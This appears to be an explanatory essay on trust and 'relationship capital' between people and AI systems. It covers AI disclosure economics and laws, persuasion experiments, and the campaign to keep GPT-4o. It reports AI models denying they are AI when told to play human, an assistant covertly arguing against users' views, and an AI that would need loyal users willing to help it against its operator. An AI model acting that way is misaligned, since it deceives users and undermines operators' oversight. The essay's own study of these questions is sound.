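An AI loses nothing by apologizing, so people have little reason to believe its apology unless its behavior then improves. *From Apology to Action* (2026) therefore judges AI agents' apologies by whether the agents cooperate afterwards.

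Good conduct can restore trust, but slowly. In the earlier example, discovery cut the probability of honesty from 90% to 36%. If a dishonest partner would cheat at one in five opportunities, the woman would have to see 13 opportunities pass without cheating before the probability was back above 90%. If it would cheat at only one in 20, she would have to see 55. Friendly conversation offers few opportunities to cheat, so another month of it would restore little trust.

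### When hiding an AI pays

An operator deciding whether to disclose faces a known cost now or a possible larger one later. Write d for the cost of disclosure, D for the cost of discovery and p for the chance of discovery. Disclosure is the better choice when

d < p × D

or equivalently when p > d/D. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* gives some idea of d in a single conversation. People who believed a health conspiracy theory debated it with a chatbot. If they thought it was human, their confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 percentage points more than in a control group. If they knew it was an AI, the effect was 5.9 points smaller. Suppose that discovery would wipe out the whole effect. Hiding the AI would then pay as long as the chance of discovery was below 5.9/13.8, or 43%.

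The case for disclosure is stronger when relationships last longer and there are more users, because discovery is more likely. Suppose that a label reduces an operator's gains from its users by 10%, and discovery would reduce them by 60%. The operator should disclose if the chance of discovery is above 10/60, or about 17%. If each user has a 0.1% chance per month of finding out and telling all the others, the chance of discovery is as follows.

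| Users | After a month | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 11% | 45% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Hiding the AI would be worthwhile for about 15 years with one user, 18 months with ten, less than two months with 100, and less than a week with 1,000.

The case for early disclosure may be stronger in long relationships. Discovery damages trust more when users have confided more, while labelling a bot as AI may reduce trust less over time, as happened when people learned to prefer labelled bots that treated them well.

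A fraudster who plans to disappear after a week has no future business to lose, so for him D is close to zero. The calculation also leaves out the harm concealment does to everyone else. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people's trust in AI generally fell after they dealt with the manipulative agent, whether or not they had used the interface. Honest operators bear part of the harm, and the people who were deceived bear more. Concealment can therefore be profitable for an operator even when it does more harm than good, which is a reason for the law to require disclosure.

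### What the law requires

The European Union and California both have disclosure rules in force.

| Rule | In force since | What it requires | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that people know it is an AI by the first interaction | Cases where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person; some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime |
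| California's bot law, SB 1001 | 1 July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote | Bots that clearly disclose what they are |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operators must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Customer service bots, many video game characters and simple voice assistants |

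Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty for text does not apply if a human reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The California companion law gives extra protection to users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to an AI and, during long conversations, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Users harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

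These rules leave gaps. The bot law covers sales and elections, so it probably wouldn't have applied to the AI accounts that argued about general topics on r/changemyview. A therapist who pastes a chatbot's words into a message probably falls outside Article 50's duty to identify an AI, because the client is dealing with the therapist, not directly with the AI. The rules also barely cover whose interests an AI serves, although in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, knowing a chatbot's purpose affected people far more than a plain AI label did.

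People also can't rely on asking an AI whether it is one. Gressel and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 to play a human, then asked each model five versions of the question "Are you an AI?" 20 times each. The models didn't admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers. Calling back the company or person the AI claims to represent is a safer check.

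## Whether people act on their trust in an AI

Even if people still trust an AI after learning that it is one, it has little influence unless they will also do things for it. Relationship capital exists only if people will make a sacrifice when asked. If a user calls a chatbot her friend but wouldn't give up ten minutes at its request, the chatbot has no relationship capital with her.

### Five acts in order of cost

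| Act | What the person could lose | A request that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an opinion | Very little, unless she acts on it | Think again about a new tax |
| Giving money | The amount she gives | Donate £20 to a charity |
| Making an introduction | Her credibility with someone else | Ask your cousin to meet me |
| Taking a risk | Savings, a job or safety | Lend money to someone I vouch for |
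| Staying loyal under pressure | Time, reputation and other relationships | Keep working with me although your boss objects |

The order is approximate, since a politician might find it harder to change her mind in public than to give away £100. Introductions rank above gifts because a person will soon forget losing £20, but a cousin who has a bad experience after an introduction may not take that person's next recommendation seriously.

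A costly act is evidence of a relationship only if the person wouldn't have done the same for a stranger. Write K for the share of people who agree when an AI they know makes a request, and S for the share who agree when an unfamiliar AI makes the same request in the same words. The relationship adds

K − S

Suppose 40% of users would donate £20 if asked by an assistant they had used for a year, and 35% would if asked by a chatbot they had just started using. The year of use then accounts for only five percentage points. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only how people respond to a chatbot that is new to them.

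### Twelve weeks with one assistant

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people time to get to know an assistant before it tried to influence them. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For four weeks, participants used the assistant for paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

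The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The instruction limited this to once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of these to have a single conversation, inside the final survey, with another chatbot that openly argued against their view. About 81% of the 632 answered that survey, a similar share to the other groups.

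| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support, as a yes-or-no vote | 1 point (could be chance) | 21 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

Many people never encountered the covert argument. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then gave everyone on the platform an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

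Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the argument shifted the views of the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they did not change their minds more. A sentence or two in passing was probably too little to persuade anyone.

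The effect was 0.060 among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among those who hadn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the experiment could reliably have detected only a gap of about 0.12 or more, which is over three times the overall effect. Trust may have helped the assistant persuade people, but the experiment was too small to show it.

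Participants had the open conversation with a chatbot they had only just met, and it moved them ten times as much as a familiar assistant did. But the new chatbot also argued at length about a single subject, so a fair comparison would need a group whose familiar assistant argued just as openly. A pilot in the third week came close to this. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the platform's assistant, and a version that favoured social media moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. More than half of that effect remained three weeks later. No group had the same discussion with an unfamiliar chatbot, though, so the pilot can't show what familiarity added.

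People exposed to the covert argument were also slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and was trying to persuade them. They trusted it and used it about as much as other participants, but they were less willing to recommend it to a friend or to keep using it, by 0.13 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale. These differences were only just statistically significant. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held ten conversations, which may be why those with doubts did not leave.

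### Debate champions and fundraisers

A stranger can be very persuasive in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* studied 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. They then competed for prizes of up to £1,000 by arguing over text with British adults who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

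The debaters moved attitudes by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. After eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at once, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at their length and speed, and it then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

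The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can write, and has little to do with a bond between the two parties. It doesn't depend much on honesty either, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who received more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

The researchers then tested whether people would also give money. They recruited 18 fundraisers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking with a fundraiser or the AI for about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6p more on average and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

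About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and could donate again. By then, neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect. In the earlier experiments, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Participants' memory of the conversations faded over the same periods.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

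*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), later published in the journal PNAS, reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

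The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation an average of 8p more from a bonus. They could raise more money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and those who had talked to the AI about the petition clicked 2.3 more times. This was the only result that involved tedious effort, and it depended on a single petition, about child poverty.

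Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that an AI that changes more minds gets more signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. These comparisons are too few to rule out a moderate link. But supplying information about the issue, one of the best ways to change opinions, produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies.

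Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. So the AI got people to act largely by prompting them to do something they already approved of. A change of opinion doesn't predict whether people will act for an AI, so an assessor who wants to know has to ask them to act.

### Influence without a relationship

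These results bear on the disagreement between Grace and Bostrom over whether social skill can replace a history of dealings. For small acts it clearly can, since a new acquaintance with enough to say can get a signature or 21p. But using skill in place of a relationship doesn't create one. A door-to-door salesman can sell a vacuum cleaner to a woman he has never met, but he can't come back a year later and expect her to lend him £500.

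Relationship capital is useful mainly when the argument for a request is weak. It lets someone make a request, even repeatedly, when the only good reason to agree is who is asking. The participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* did not know anyone who tried to persuade them, and the researchers caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

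To measure a relationship, an assessor should therefore use requests that give no reasons. A familiar AI and an unfamiliar one could each ask for a favour, with its size varying from person to person. Suppose half the users would agree to a dull task for the familiar AI if it took an hour, but for the unfamiliar one, half would agree only if it took 20 minutes. The relationship is then worth about 40 minutes of their time. A second request a month later would show whether the goodwill lasts or whether people were just being polite.

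### Introductions and larger risks

There is much less evidence about introductions. Some participants in the basic income experiment said they would be less willing to recommend the assistant, even though their reported trust hadn't changed, so vouching for something to a friend may be a more sensitive test than a question about trust. But people risk nothing by saying they would recommend an assistant. A better measure would be how many friends turn up when the assistant asks for an introduction.

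There is even less evidence about serious risks. About ten of 22 people installed a harmless app when an undisclosed AI asked them to after a week of messages, and people often follow an AI adviser's answers when they lose nothing by being wrong. Neither involves a risk comparable to lending someone £200,000. Researchers can hardly ask participants to risk their savings, so they may have to study risks that people take of their own accord.

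Someone who lets an AI agent pay her bills could lose a lot if it makes a mistake, but she takes that risk to save herself time. This may show trust or only reliance, but she isn't doing the agent a favour. She would show relationship capital if she took a risk that benefited the AI or the person it worked for, but not herself.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of people making an effort for an AI began on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, and many users liked its warm manner. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) describes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

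In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The protests grew again. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that they were continuing in October. The table combines figures from that article with a count of posts from Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

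| What people did | How many |
|---|---|
| Signed the main petition, by October 2026 | 23,930 people |
| Posted on X under the campaign's hashtag, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts |
| Held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February | Just over 30 people |

Far fewer people take part when more is demanded of them. People at the vigil brought hundreds of paper cranes and put up messages about how GPT-4o had helped users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that others tried to make replacements. The #keep4o movement also threatened to cancel subscriptions en masse in *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026). 量子位 mentions screenshots of cancelled subscriptions but gives no total, which would have shown how many people were willing to give something up.

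Campaigners had several motives. Lai studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model, while 13% described depending on it for work. Of the 22,879 posts in which Wu found a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, more than any other reason. Another 29% appealed to users' rights and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has so far checked only some of the results. The average account posted about ten times, so the most devoted users count for more than they would in a survey.

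Some people see the campaign as a warning. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic argued GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions the same concern and suggests that the protests expressed grief rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. Grief may well explain some of the posts, but it doesn't explain those about work and users' rights as well. There is also no sign that GPT-4o asked anyone to campaign for it.

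It is also unclear how much of the effort was for the model's sake. Most campaigners wanted to keep using GPT-4o, just as fans of a cancelled television series write letters because they want to watch it. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. The second request is harder to explain by a wish to keep using the model, because a promise not to delete the weights would not have let users talk to it. People who made that request without hoping for access were showing something closer to loyalty.

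Many supporters also persisted under social pressure. A member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly hoped that the model "dies soon", and other critics called its users addicted or delusional. About 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to such descriptions. Defending an attachment to a chatbot in public can be quite embarrassing, though less so for people who use pseudonyms.

### What the campaign achieved

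The August protest won GPT-4o another six months in ChatGPT. OpenAI also acknowledged that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These were real concessions, although OpenAI may have made them to keep paying customers rather than out of sympathy for their attachment.

After that, the campaign achieved little. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this and kept doing it. Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure, pointing out that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and that the system often switched paying users back to GPT-5. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the announced date. Developers could still reach some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut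 down the last general-purpose ones on 14 January 2027.

According to 量子位, the campaign's demands shrank from bringing the model back to preserving it, and OpenAI never answered the later ones. Lyndon Johnson could collect favours from senators who had votes, but GPT-4o's supporters had no say in OpenAI's decisions. They could embarrass the company or stop paying it, and by 2026 there were too few of them for either to work.

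### Who owns the goodwill

The campaign also shows how hard it is to say who holds the relationship capital an AI builds. People were loyal to GPT-4o by name, but the model couldn't contact them or decide when they could contact it. OpenAI controlled both. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the hidden campaign required only one extra paragraph in the assistant's instructions, which shows how easily a company could misuse such control. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises a similar concern about persuasion in general. Even if everyone had equal access to the best AI systems, their makers could gain power by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

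However, a company can control a relationship without owning the goodwill in it. OpenAI couldn't transfer people's affection for GPT-4o to GPT-5, and its attempt turned many of them against the company. The most common subject in Wu's collection was how the company had handled the dispute and whether users could still trust it, which accounted for 15% of the posts clear enough to classify.

Companies can handle such relationships with more care, although they still decide whether the relationships continue. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still lets paying users talk to it.

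When an AI acts for someone else, much of the goodwill may go to that person or organisation. Save the Children received the money that the AI raised, and Matt Robb got the bad rating when Muse misled the keyboard buyer. If a manager's AI assistant arranges meetings considerately, her contacts will probably think better of her. She can then change assistants without losing those contacts.

Users also own part of the relationship, because an assistant's knowledge of its user is fairly easy to move. When participants joined Velez and colleagues' platform, those who already used an AI could ask it to write a "handoff document" describing their preferences, which the new assistant then followed. An assistant's manner, which is what many of GPT-4o's supporters missed, is harder to copy.

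As explained earlier, changing the model can show whether people were loyal to it. An assessor can test loyalty to the other parties in the same way, by changing one at a time and asking for the same favour again. If people refuse after the same model moves to another company, they had trusted the original company. If they refuse once the AI starts working for someone else, their goodwill was towards its previous employer. The assessor should tell people about each change before they answer, because otherwise the test will only show whether they noticed it.

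To have relationship capital of its own, an AI would need a way to reach people that its operator couldn't block, and those people would have to be willing to help it against the operator's wishes. Thousands of GPT-4o's supporters opposed its operator, OpenAI, at least enough to sign a petition. But the model couldn't ask them for anything once OpenAI had switched it off.
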